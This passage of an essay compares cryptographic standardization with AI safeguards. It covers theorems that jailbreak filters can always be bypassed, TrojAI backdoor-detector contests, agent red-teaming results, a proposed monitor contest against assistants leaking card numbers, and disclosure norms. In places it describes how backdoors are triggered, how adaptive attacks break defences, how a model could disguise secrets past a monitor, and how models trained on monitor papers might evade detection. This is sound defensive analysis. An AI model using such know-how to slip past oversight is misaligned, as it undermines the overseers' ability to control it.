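Vassilev concludes that some forbidden prompts will get past any guardrails. A second theorem extends the conclusion to real models, which limit prompt length but still accept far more possible prompts than anyone could test.

The conclusion goes further than these four steps. They show that a checker cannot prove certain facts about the length of programs, but a filter does not need to prove them to block a prompt. A finite filter could be impossible to get past if it blocked every prompt, though it would be useless. The practical claim therefore also depends on the premise that a useful product must accept ordinary language. Vassilev argues for this separately, pointing out that the ambiguity of language lets people hide a harmful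 purpose in endless ways.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on filters placed outside a model. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles (messages that nobody can open without doing a set amount of computation) and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. It applies to filters that run much faster than the model and whose builders can send the model prompts but cannot see its weights. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts that the filter cannot tell from the innocent ones.

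The proof is a reduction, as in the stream cipher example, but here it shows that the defender cannot succeed. A fast filter that recognised the harmful prompts could also detect what was inside a time-lock puzzle before the puzzle could be solved, which the assumption rules out.

The theorem is narrower than Quanta Magazine's headline. It shows that some models defeat every fast outside filter, and the team proved this by building a model with a special mode that an ordinary model might not have. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body may have to filter models it cannot inspect, so its filter would have to work for all of them. They also observe that companies do use filters much smaller than the models they guard.

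Ball and colleagues' theorem on output filters covers even filters that run for longer than the model. But it concerns harm that is very hard to recognise, such as damage that a business plan causes only in the long run. They accept that a good output filter is simple to build when harm is easy to recognise. Neither theorem rules out probes, which read the model's internal activations, and they recommend that auditors get access to model weights.

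### The cost of an attack

Even a proof that some attack always exists would not make a safeguard worthless. An attacker can in principle defeat AES, or any other cipher whose key is much shorter than the messages it protects, by trying every key until one produces readable text. Cryptographers still trust AES because trying all $2^{128}$ keys would take about 11 trillion years, even at a billion billion keys per second.

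NIST draws a similar lesson from Vassilev's proof. It says it aims to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have, which it expects to require continual monitoring and updates. The proof doesn't show how to find a successful prompt, so defenders can still make one hard to find.

NIST's measure differs from the usual one in cryptography, though. Discovering an attack and repeating it can take very different amounts of effort. The model usage behind the seven-round AES attack cost about $100,000, and checking the result took two researchers nearly a month. Anyone can now read the method, but nobody has the computing power to carry it out. With a language model, an attack may take experts weeks to discover and then take others almost no effort to repeat. Publishing an attack on AES therefore leaves its users as safe as before unless the attack is practical to run, whereas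 publishing a working jailbreak can make a safeguard nearly useless until the developer responds.

Anyone writing a standard for safeguards would therefore have to assume that attackers know every published method. They would also need to date any estimate of the effort needed to find a new one, because AI models are making such searches easier. Language models also have no accepted equivalent of reduced-round ciphers, so when testers fail to get past a safeguard, they usually cannot tell whether they were close.

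### Cryptography in the 1990s or before Shannon

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier compares the study of attacks on machine learning with cryptanalysis in the 1990s in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier on Security, first published in 2020 and reposted in 2023). Attacks came easily then too and soon defeated new defences, but the science settled as researchers learned how attack and defence interact. Schneier expects machine learning to follow the same course, after which most attackers will target the ordinary software around the model, as they do with encryption. He adds that the comparison is limited because machine learning lacks the mathematical foundations of cryptography.

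In his lecture, Carlini asked whether the field resembles cryptography in the 1990s and answered "Maybe not", because he saw it as closer to cryptography before Shannon. In the 1940s Claude Shannon defined secrecy mathematically, so that a perfectly secret cipher leaves an eavesdropper knowing no more about the message than before. Until then, people could invent and break ciphers but could not state exactly what a good one should achieve. To support the comparison, Carlini showed altered pictures that were all equally far from the original by a standard measure. If the measure cannot separate a trivial change from a serious one, a defence that scores well on it may still fail at what people care about. In a later lecture, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini added that cryptographers had needed less than six years to produce a nearly perfect cipher, AES, while machine learning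 researchers had worked for longer and were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break.

Carlini's comparison is the better one on definitions. Cryptographers in the 1990s already had definitions of security from Shannon and from Goldwasser and Micali, so they were learning to build ciphers that met a known goal, while alignment researchers still disagree about theirs. Schneier may still be right that defences will improve and attackers will turn to other software, because engineers can make systems safer without a complete theory.

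Carlini's view of language models has become somewhat more hopeful. In a guest lecture recorded in Cakar's *CS 2881r Week 3*, a student's notes on a Harvard course, he said that defending them is very hard but seems more tractable than the image problem. He described a system of classifiers that only a few of about two thousand participants could fully defeat on the most dangerous questions. But he still showed the table of success rates and called current security evaluations in machine learning "ill-defined". A cryptographer could not publish a cipher just because several people had tried for a few hours to break it and failed.

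### Narrower properties with a usable definition

Like Schwinn and colleagues, Rando and colleagues advise researchers who want scientific progress to work on smaller, well-defined problems. Some already exist. The best developed is **differential privacy**, which limits how much any one training example can affect a trained model. Let $M$ be a training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one example. The procedure meets the definition if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

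$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, adding or removing one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%. The guarantee comes from the training procedure, so nobody has to understand the finished model. Carlini told the Harvard students that this kind of defence made him most optimistic, although it slows training and makes models less useful. It protects the privacy of people in the training data but doesn't make the model refuse harmful requests.

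**Robustness to small changes** also has an exact definition. Evans describes methods that translate a neural network into equations and inequalities, then check whether any picture within a fixed distance of a given one would get a different label. If none would, the network is proven robust without a judge, but only for that picture and that distance.

**Limits on actions** may be more useful for AI agents. "This program must never delete the customer database" describes an event that a computer can recognise, unlike "this answer must not be harmful". In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) examines how well a gatekeeper can enforce such rules when approving programs that an AI assistant writes. If a program breaks the rule, running it for long enough will reveal the violation. But no procedure can confirm, for every program that obeys the rule, that it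 will never break it. Some programs take the forbidden action only if a calculation finishes, and no general method can tell whether a calculation will ever finish.

A time limit removes the logical obstacle, though in the worst case the gatekeeper must run the program for nearly the whole limit to be sure. A gatekeeper can also approve only programs that come with a proof of safety, though it will then reject some safe ones. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the hard cases come mainly from programs designed to cause them, so the gatekeeper might reject few safe programs in ordinary use. A standard could therefore give an exact definition of a break for this kind of rule. The definition would cover forbidden actions that the gatekeeper can observe, but not bad advice or misleading text.

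A standards body could still set a line by convention for harmful answers in general. It could fix a written policy, a panel of judges, the attacker's access to the model and a budget of hours and attempts, then call a safeguard broken if attackers exceed a stated success rate. Testers would need about three million independent attempts without a success to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of attack they had tried. Developers and auditors could agree on when a safeguard had failed such a test, but a pass would be much weaker evidence of safety than a reduction or a measured security margin.

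## Open competitions to choose a method

Once there is an agreed test of failure, an organizer can invite some people to submit methods and others to try to break them. NIST has chosen a cipher, a hash function and several post-quantum algorithms this way. Post-quantum algorithms are meant to withstand attack by quantum computers. AI researchers have held contests too, but most ranked people or programs without choosing a method for others to use.

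### How NIST chose its algorithms

By the mid-1990s, DES, the US government's standard cipher, had a key so short that a determined attacker could try every possible key. NIST issued a call for a replacement in September 1997. It wanted an unclassified, publicly disclosed cipher that anyone in the world could use without royalties, according to *Second Advanced Encryption Standard Candidate Conference* (1999). Every entry had to encrypt data in 128-bit blocks and accept keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Security was the most important criterion under the contest rules, reproduced on the archive page *AES*, but NIST also considered speed, memory use and simplicity.

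NIST accepted 15 candidates in 1998 and asked researchers to analyse them. Public attacks eliminated the weak designs, and NIST kept five finalists (NIST, 2001). Nobody had broken any of the five, and in 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, largely on practical grounds. It judged that Rijndael had an adequate security margin and that some rivals, such as Serpent, had a high one, but Rijndael ran fast on almost every kind of hardware.

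The contest for a new hash function, SHA-3, began in 2007, after researchers found serious weaknesses in the functions MD5 and SHA-1. NIST worried that their replacement, SHA-2, might fail in the same way because its design was similar. In 2012 it picked Keccak from 51 accepted entries, partly because Keccak works so differently from SHA-2 that a single attack is unlikely to break both. SHA-2 has held up, and both are still standards.

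The post-quantum contest opened in 2016 and covered two tasks, agreeing on keys and signing documents. In July 2022, after three rounds, NIST selected four algorithms and kept four others for further study (*Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*). Three of the four winners relied on lattice problems, so NIST started another signature contest that year to avoid depending on one kind of mathematics (The Quantum Insider, *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round*, 2026).

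| Contest | Call | Entries accepted | Left after each cut | Selection | First final standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1997 | 15 | 5 | 2000 | 2001 |
| SHA-3 | 2007 | 51 | 14, then 5 | 2012 | 2015 |
| Post-quantum | 2016 | 69 | 26, then 15 | 2022 | 2024 |
| Additional signatures | 2022 | 40 | 14, then 9 | Still open | None yet |

NIST spent 18 months on the second round of its signature contest, then announced the remaining candidates in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*. The third round should take about two years, and the designers may update their entries. HAWK is one of the nine, so its designers can still respond during the contest to the weakness that Claude Mythos Preview found.

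The designs in these contests were public from the start, and none of the contests relied on a hidden test. Entrants had good reason to attack each other's work, since every break removed a competitor and built the attacker's reputation.

### Rainbow and SIKE

Two post-quantum candidates failed very late in NIST's selection process. Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of three signature finalists in February 2022, when the cryptographer Ward Beullens published an attack on it. The attack recovered a secret key at Rainbow's lowest security level in about 53 hours on a laptop. That July, NIST kept four algorithms for further study, including SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on keys. Before the month ended, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The method behind SIKE was 11 years old, and the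 attack used a theorem published in 1997.

The contest arguably worked. Both attacks came before NIST had standardized either scheme, so nobody had to remove a broken standard from products. The contest had also drawn attention to the candidates, and NIST had asked for more study of SIKE instead of approving it.

But the contest arguably came close to failing. Both schemes had survived more than four years of public review. If NIST had stopped after two rounds, it could have standardized an algorithm that a student could break over a weekend. SIKE's weakness also came from an area of mathematics that few cryptographers knew, so the number of people who had studied it was weak evidence that anyone with the relevant expertise had.

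Both arguments are sound. Together they suggest that surviving a contest is good evidence against obvious flaws but weaker evidence against attacks nobody has tried. The history of attacks on a scheme matters as well as the number of years it has survived. Rainbow had already lost some of its security to an improved attack in 2020, whereas even the new attack on AES left AES's security margin unchanged. UOV, the simpler scheme that Rainbow's designers built on, remains unbroken and is one of the nine current signature candidates. A decline in security is harder to see in AI safeguards because they have no measured security margin.

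### The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed the AI contest closest in design to NIST's. Defenders would submit an image classifier for a simple task, telling birds from bicycles. The classifier could label each picture "bird" or "bicycle", or decline to answer. Attackers would get the full code and the trained model, and could submit any picture, made by any method. A defence would be broken if the classifier confidently called even one picture a bicycle when a panel of people unanimously agreed that it clearly showed a bird.

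The rules required a classifier to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, because one that never answered would never be wrong. It also had to process at least one image a minute on a standard graphics chip and resist every attack already submitted. The first defence to last 90 days would win half the prize money, and attackers would win the other half. Organizers would publish each week's attacks at the end of that week so that everyone could learn from them.

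Before the main contest, the organizers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks, totalling 2,100 altered pictures. An ordinary classifier that got every clean picture right scored 1.6% against one of the attacks. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on all three. The organizers then announced on the project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, that they were checking the entry and preparing to launch the main contest. The page still carried that announcement in November 2025, so the main contest apparently never took place.

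The warm-up therefore left the main question open. Brown and colleagues had expected many entries to do well against the three known attacks and fail against others, so they wanted live attackers. A perfect score against 2,100 fixed pictures is a much weaker result than surviving 90 days of attacks by people who can study the model and try anything.

### TrojAI's tests of backdoor detectors

TrojAI, by contrast, ran for years. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the programme to find backdoors, also called trojans. A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but labels anyone wearing a certain patch as a civilian. IARPA paid four lead contractors and their partners to build detectors, and other researchers could also enter.

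NIST ran the contest rounds. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, describe the procedure:

1. NIST trained a collection of models, about half of them with backdoors, and split it into three sets.
2. It published the first set with labels, so that teams could develop their detectors.
3. Teams submitted detectors as sealed software packages, roughly once every 12 hours at most. NIST ran them on the second, hidden set, on machines with no network connection, and posted the scores.
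4. NIST used the third set, the holdout, to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the second.

Over the whole programme NIST built 19,264 models, from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion parameters.

For each model, a detector gave the probability $p$ that it contained a backdoor. The main score in the early rounds was cross-entropy:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

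Here $y_i$ is 1 if model $i$ has a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A detector that always gives a probability of 50% scores 0.693. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (TrojAI, 2020) gives the target for Round 1 as half of that, 0.3465, which a detector would reach by giving the right answer a probability of about 71% every time. A trial round had looked easy, with the detector in *Cassandra* (2020) scoring 0.16, but the later rounds were harder. The table gives the best score by a single detector on each hidden set. The best detector was not always the same one.

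| Round | Task of the models | Best on test set | Best on holdout set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classifying images | 0.303 | 0.225 |
| 2 | Classifying images | 0.324 | 0.383 |
| 3 | Classifying images | 0.299 | 0.293 |
| 4 | Classifying images | 0.322 | 0.318 |
| 5 | Judging the tone of reviews | 0.252 | 0.241 |
| 6 | Judging the tone of reviews | 0.255 | 0.296 |
| 7 | Finding names in text | 0.297 | 0.322 |
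| 8 | Answering questions from a text | 0.307 | 0.399 |
| 9 | Three language tasks combined | 0.326 | 0.391 |

The best detectors beat guessing by a wide margin in all nine rounds. But on the holdout set, they would have missed the Round 1 target in Rounds 2, 8 and 9. In Round 8, the score of the detector that led on the test set worsened from 0.307 to 0.436 on the holdout set, and it dropped to fourth place.

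Scoring by cross-entropy distorted the contest because it penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, for example by never answering 0 or 1. NIST later made the AUC its main score. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

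### What TrojAI found about overfitting

Reese and colleagues checked whether detectors were memorizing the published models, and found that some early entries were. They also checked whether teams were learning about the hidden test set through repeated submissions. They saw no sign of this in the Round 4 entries that the evaluators examined, because scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout.

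Specialization was a larger problem. Rounds 2, 3 and 4 all covered image classification, and the evaluators tested detectors from each round on the models from the other two. Several did well only in their own round, although one team's entries became more general over time. According to NIST's page *Results*, a leaderboard score applies only to the dataset used and does not show how good a detector is in general.

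The contest for language models gives the clearest warning that winning entries may do worse on other models. Its test set had just 12 models, according to NIST's page *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, and four teams' best entries each had a perfect AUC. Reese and colleagues then tried those four entries on models whose backdoors worked less reliably. Results varied widely, and in the worst case detection fell to about the level of guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, the same kind of change had lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

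Test builders can also leave clues by accident. NIST used fixed phrases, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", as triggers in some language models. After training on the phrase, a model given the first word would produce the other two. This made the backdoor very easy to detect, so NIST had to change how it made triggers.

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* that a much simpler method than most could solve many of these contests. Their detector looks for a weighted sum of a model's parameters that separates clean models from backdoored ones, and it never runs the suspect model. Such a sum exists for most of the datasets. The method needs labeled models with the same architecture, which a contest organizer provides but a company that has downloaded one suspicious model may not have. Reese and colleagues point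 out that backdoors are also easier to find when every model is fine-tuned from the same starting point, because a detector can examine what changed.

The final report concludes that reducing the threat is feasible but not simple. Clean models sometimes learn shortcuts that look like backdoors, such as associating cows with grass, and these caused many false alarms. Nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain it is gone. The report calls for dedicated teams or a certification body to test models before critical use, but it doesn't recommend a particular detector.

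### A large public contest for attackers

Public red-teaming contests, in which people try to make AI systems break their rules, usually reward the attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest, in which participants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts, about one in 30, caused an agent to violate its policy. When the researchers later reused the strongest attacks as a test, nearly all agents violated most of the policies within 10 to 100 attempts.

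A contest in which participants attack different companies' models can compare those models and supply attacks for future tests. But it cannot identify the best defence, because participants cannot enter their own.

| Contest | What entrants submitted | Who attacked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES, SHA-3 and post-quantum | Algorithms | Rival entrants and anyone else | NIST selected standards |
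| Unrestricted Adversarial Examples | Image classifiers | Fixed attacks in the warm-up; anyone in the planned main stage | Warm-up scores only |
| TrojAI | Backdoor detectors | Nobody during a round; NIST prepared the models in advance | A ranking of detectors |
| Agent red-teaming, 2025 | Attacks | The entrants | A ranking of attackers and data on the agents |

The AI contests had most of the parts of a cryptographic competition, but none tested competing defences against live attackers and then chose one.

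### A contest for one monitor

Suppose a standards body wanted a monitor to stop customer-service assistants from revealing customers' card numbers. This harm is narrow enough to test with a game like the one that defines secure encryption. The organizer puts a random 16-digit number in the assistant's records. The attacker talks to the assistant, sees only the answers that the monitor lets through, then submits one number and wins if it matches. Nobody has to judge whether an answer was harmful, and it doesn't matter how the assistant disguised the number. A blind guess would succeed once in $10^{16}$ tries.

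Each team would submit a classifier that reads the conversation and the assistant's draft answer, then passes or blocks the answer. The classifier would work from text because a probe that reads an assistant's internal activations would work with only that assistant. Teams would fix the blocking threshold in advance and publish the code, weights and training data, so that the classifier could not depend on secrecy. As in TrojAI, the organizer would run entries in sealed packages.

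A monitor could keep any number from leaking by blocking every answer, so the organizer would run each entry on 100,000 hidden, harmless conversations about orders, refunds and lost cards, and reject any entry that blocked more than 100 answers. A monitor that wrongly blocks one answer in 1,000 on average would usually block between about 80 and 120 in this test, so teams would need to aim for a lower rate. The monitor could also use no more than 5% of the computing power that the assistant uses, which would stop teams from simply entering a second large model.

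Teams would practise on a public set of conversations. Once a month they could test their methods on a hidden set and learn only whether they had met each limit. The organizer would keep a third set, written by different people, and use it once at the end.

Every monitor that met the limits would face 90 days of public attack, the period Brown and colleagues proposed. The last few would then face another year, with larger prizes. Half the money would go to attackers, and teams could earn it by breaking their rivals' entries. Attackers would have up to 20 conversations to extract each number.

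**Elimination.** An attacker would submit a complete procedure, and the organizer would try it on 1,000 fresh numbers. If it recovered ten or more, the monitor would be eliminated. Brown and colleagues' one-mistake rule is simpler, but today it might eliminate every entry in the first week and leave nothing to compare. Requiring a repeatable attack also separates a real weakness from a lucky conversation. In the final year, the limit could drop to one number in 1,000. A team could repair a broken monitor, but the repaired version would have to stop all earlier attacks and start its 90 days again. If no entry survived, the organizer would announce no winner.

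### Where the contest would strain

Overfitting would be hard to prevent, because a monitor learns from examples and its false-alarm rate can only be measured on more examples. A cipher has no hidden test set to memorize, since cryptanalysts attack its published definition. Monthly pass-or-fail results would reveal far less than TrojAI's scores did, though a team could get more results by entering under several names. Asking each team for a contact at its institution, as TrojAI did, would help prevent this. The conversations could also contain clues, like the thermometer phrase. If the organizer's invented customers all wrote in a similar style, a monitor might learn that style and block real customers far more often.

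Publishing attacks would also cause a problem, because teams would train on them. After a few months, a monitor's success against old attacks would be weak evidence that it could catch new ones. The organizer would have to keep paying people to invent new attacks and report how many hours they had spent. Otherwise, ninety days without a successful attack could mean that nobody skilled had tried. Even a long survival can end suddenly, as Rainbow's did after 17 years.

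The assistants would change too. NIST took more than four years to produce AES and about eight to produce its first post-quantum standards, while AI companies replace their main models within months. A newer assistant might follow an attacker's instructions more skilfully and disguise a number in ways that an older monitor cannot read. The organizer could test every monitor with several assistants, including some the teams had never seen, and add new ones each round. It should also keep one assistant the same in every round, to tell whether a monitor had improved or the assistants had become easier to guard. Even so, the winner's certificate would cover only the assistants used in the contest, unless the organizer kept it running and added each new model as it came out.

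The scoring method would also limit what the contest could cover. A planted number works for testing whether secrets leak, but not for dangerous advice, which would again need a judge. Brown and colleagues could ask for a unanimous panel because almost everyone can recognise a bicycle, but judges could disagree about whether a partly correct answer on weapons meant the monitor had been broken.

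## Public attack and the disclosure of weaknesses

Researchers keep attacking a cryptographic algorithm long after the competition that selected it. The seven-round attack on AES appeared 26 years after NIST chose the cipher. Cryptographers trust AES largely because many people have published attempts to break it and none has come near a practical attack. The third premise of the case for alignment standards depends on this practice also working for AI. It would work only if publishing attacks on safeguards helps defenders more than it helps criminals.

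### When a failed attack counts as evidence

A failed attack can mean that a system is strong, or only that the attacker lacked the information, skill or time to break it. Cryptographers try to rule out the second explanation. They publish complete specifications, so attackers can study the mathematics instead of working out how the algorithm operates, and they state what the algorithm should withstand. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* recommends a threat model, which lists what a system guarantees, against which threats and under which conditions, and what it does not cover. If someone disproves one of the stated assumptions, other designers can quickly drop every idea that relied on it.

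Attackers also need a reason to spend months on work that may lead nowhere. Security conferences now regularly accept papers that describe attacks, and researchers get credit for good ones. But such papers were once controversial, and some companies responded to early reports of flaws with legal threats. Defenders of attack papers argue that criminals may find a flaw even if nobody publishes it, and that publication teaches other designers what to avoid. Security researchers generally expect an attack paper to include a fix or some wider insight too.

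Prize money also encourages public attacks. In 1991 the company RSA offered prizes for factoring large numbers of the kind its encryption relies on, and a team eventually factored a 512-bit number. This gave users public evidence that 512-bit keys were no longer safe.

Finally, the attention has to last for years and come from people with the right skills. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* cites Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers promptly fix the bugs. His warning qualifies the common saying among programmers that with enough eyeballs all bugs are shallow.

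### Thirteen broken defences

Machine learning researchers also publish their methods, and those methods have always attracted plenty of attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested 13 published defences for image classifiers and broke all of them. The designers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are built with knowledge of the particular defence, but theirs were too weak. The team chose the 13 partly for their teaching value, so the result does not show what share of all defences would fail. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported similar results for language models. Adaptive attacks defeated most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the designers had reported almost no successful attacks.

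Researchers knew how to attack these defences, but the designers had little reason to use the strongest attacks on their own work, because a designer who breaks their own defence may lose a publication. Cryptographers who propose a cipher, by contrast, gain little until other people have tried to break it and failed.

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that ordinary AI research rewards good average performance and gives people little reason to publish negative results or attack each other's claims. Safety researchers must instead show what a system cannot be made to do, so if a model passes 99.9% of its tests, they should be most interested in the 0.1% it fails.

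As a first check, Navaie scored ten alignment papers on five practices:

| Practice | Papers that met the standard |
|---|---|
| Discussing remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 of 10 |
| Reporting worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 |
| Citing an independent check of the central claim | 0 of 10 |

An independent check could be a replication, an outside audit or a test by an external team of attackers. Navaie scored all ten papers alone, and with so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and a second scorer, is in progress.

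The zero is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a new paper can seldom cite an independent check before other researchers have had time to make one. Many new cryptography papers would fail the same test. A more informative measure would count how many defences other teams tested within a few years of publication, and how many developers stopped using those that failed.

Researchers also have limited access to many of the most important AI safeguards, which run inside commercial products, whereas anyone can attack AES with a copy of the standard and a computer. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* reports that the terms of service of many leading AI tools forbid or discourage research into their flaws. Developers have also told some researchers to remove parts of their findings. The record therefore suggests that so many weak defences looked strong because of weak incentives and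 limited access, rather than a lack of attacks.

Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for safety research, one of which is independent verification. It includes four levels of disclosure, so that researchers can let someone check their claims while protecting dangerous details or trade secrets. The code would make the evidence easier to audit, but it would not certify any AI system as safe. Navaie recognises that a laboratory that adopted strict rules on its own could fall behind competitors, so journals, funders and laboratories would have to coordinate.

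### The case for secrecy

The simplest argument against publishing an attack on an AI safeguard is that readers can use it at once, often with no special skill. Security researchers face the same problem with ordinary software. Under **full disclosure**, the finder of a flaw publishes all the details immediately. Under **coordinated disclosure**, the finder first tells the developer in private and publishes after a delay that allows time for a fix. Security researchers mostly favour coordinated disclosure, but they still expect eventual publication so that everyone affected learns of the flaw.

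A second argument is that AI companies may be able to fix their products without anyone publishing the weakness. Thousands of companies have built AES into their devices, and nobody could replace it everywhere without telling all of them. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can change a monitor for every customer without telling anyone, so an attack might no longer work by the time outsiders learned of it.

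When a company fixes a weakness privately, only its own customers benefit. Other companies use similar refusal training and monitors, so the same attack may work on their products. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the company has repaired the underlying weakness or merely blocked the one attack it heard about, a habit Williams-King and colleagues criticise. Models with published weights are a harder case because their developers cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Publishing an attack on such a model could cause lasting harm, but businesses that build on the model need to know about the weakness.

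The third argument is that a paper on how a monitor catches deception could end up in the training data of a language model that the monitor will later watch. That model might then be better at avoiding detection. This problem has no counterpart in cryptography, because a cipher does not change when someone writes a paper about it.

One reply, suggested by Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a monitor is fragile if it works only while the model knows nothing about it, because the model might learn about it even if the developer never publishes the design. A developer could publish the monitor's design and error rates but keep the test scenarios secret and replace them regularly, much as people change cryptographic keys. The comparison is loose, though, because a computer can generate a new random key instantly, and the old key gives no clue to it. Good test scenarios take people a long time to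 write, and a model that has seen the old ones may recognise the new ones.

### Where transparency does not carry over

*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* recommends that AI developers adopt much of the security field's approach, including explicit threat models, rewards for outside scrutiny and a clear process for reporting flaws. It also identifies several ways AI differs.

Training data is one obstacle to disclosure. Engineers can usually publish a security system's design without publishing the private data inside it. An AI model's design reveals little without the training data, but publishing that data may expose private information or create legal trouble. Releasing the weights instead does not fully solve the problem, because attackers can sometimes recover training examples from them.

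Metrics are another case, because people can game a score more easily once they know how it works. Publishing a reward model could make it less useful, but if the developer hid it, outside reviewers couldn't examine a central part of how the developer shaped the AI model. The paper finds no good parallel in security for a system that becomes less useful just because its details are public.

Reporting a flaw in a model is also more complicated. Someone who finds a bug in a web browser usually knows which company to tell. If a model reveals private records from its training data, the people in those records also have an interest, which may conflict with the developer's. The paper therefore warns against copying security's disclosure procedures exactly.

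Besides prompting repairs, published attacks can help a field clarify or abandon its goals, as the history of anonymization shows. Companies once removed names from personal records and assumed that the remaining data was safe to release. In the 2000s, outsiders identified people in datasets that AOL and Netflix had published. No anonymization technique proved perfect, and organizations became less willing to publish sensitive data. In the same period, researchers developed differential privacy, which let them measure some of the risks exactly. Alignment researchers also lack an agreed definition of success, and public attacks might help them find one or abandon goals that nobody can meet.

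### The lattice papers of November 2026

In late 2026, findings by AI models began to test cryptography's rules on disclosure. On 16 November, Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers results its models had found about lattice problems. It published them on 30 November. The same day, an outside panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

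The main result is a new quantum attack on problems involving module lattices, a type of lattice with extra algebraic structure that makes encryption more efficient. NIST uses module lattices in two of its post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Each module lattice consists of $k$ components of size $n$. If $k$ stays fixed, the number of steps in the attack grows roughly as

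$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

This is much slower than exponential growth. Ignoring constants, $n^{\log_2 n}$ rises from $2^{64}$ to $2^{81}$ when $n$ doubles from 256 to 512, while $2^n$ rises from $2^{256}$ to $2^{512}$. Making the components larger would therefore add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

The attack does not threaten the current standards, because its constants are enormous. CIRG estimated that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still far from practical. NIST also strengthens these algorithms by increasing $k$ and keeping $n$ at 256, so the formula for growing $n$ does not directly describe them. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will make the standards any easier to break.

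Anthropic also reported that its models had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure. CIRG treated this, together with other results that strengthen the theory, as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. It also asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack, and how much effort they had spent on each. Developers could keep the same kind of record for attacks on their safeguards.

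CIRG was new. The day before the papers appeared, Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that it had 21 members from universities, research institutions and industry, serving in a personal capacity. A security engineer at Anthropic had announced the group but described it as independent. Its website did not explain how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority. Even so, the process worked much as coordinated disclosure should. Outside experts had two weeks with the results before everyone could read the mathematics and an assessment of it.

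### Discoveries shared only with the government

Anthropic and OpenAI had also found other weaknesses, which they did not publish. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and also advises on protecting US government systems, issued a joint statement with two other federal offices. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that, according to the officials, AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affected some of the cryptography people rely on today but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of classified and military systems to move to post-quantum algorithms faster. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quoted a cryptographer who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

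Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly told the US government, but they would not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries.

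Neither the agencies nor the two companies named the affected algorithms. In a short statement on 3 December, NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring older algorithms, but did not explain what was wrong with any of them. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, found the statement unhelpful.

### What outsiders infer about elliptic curves

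Most of the speculation concerns elliptic-curve cryptography, which browsers and phones use to agree on keys and check signatures. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, searched the NSA's instructions for clues. The agency told operators to look for algorithms outside its approved lists, such as elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. These include P-256, a smaller curve used across much of the internet.

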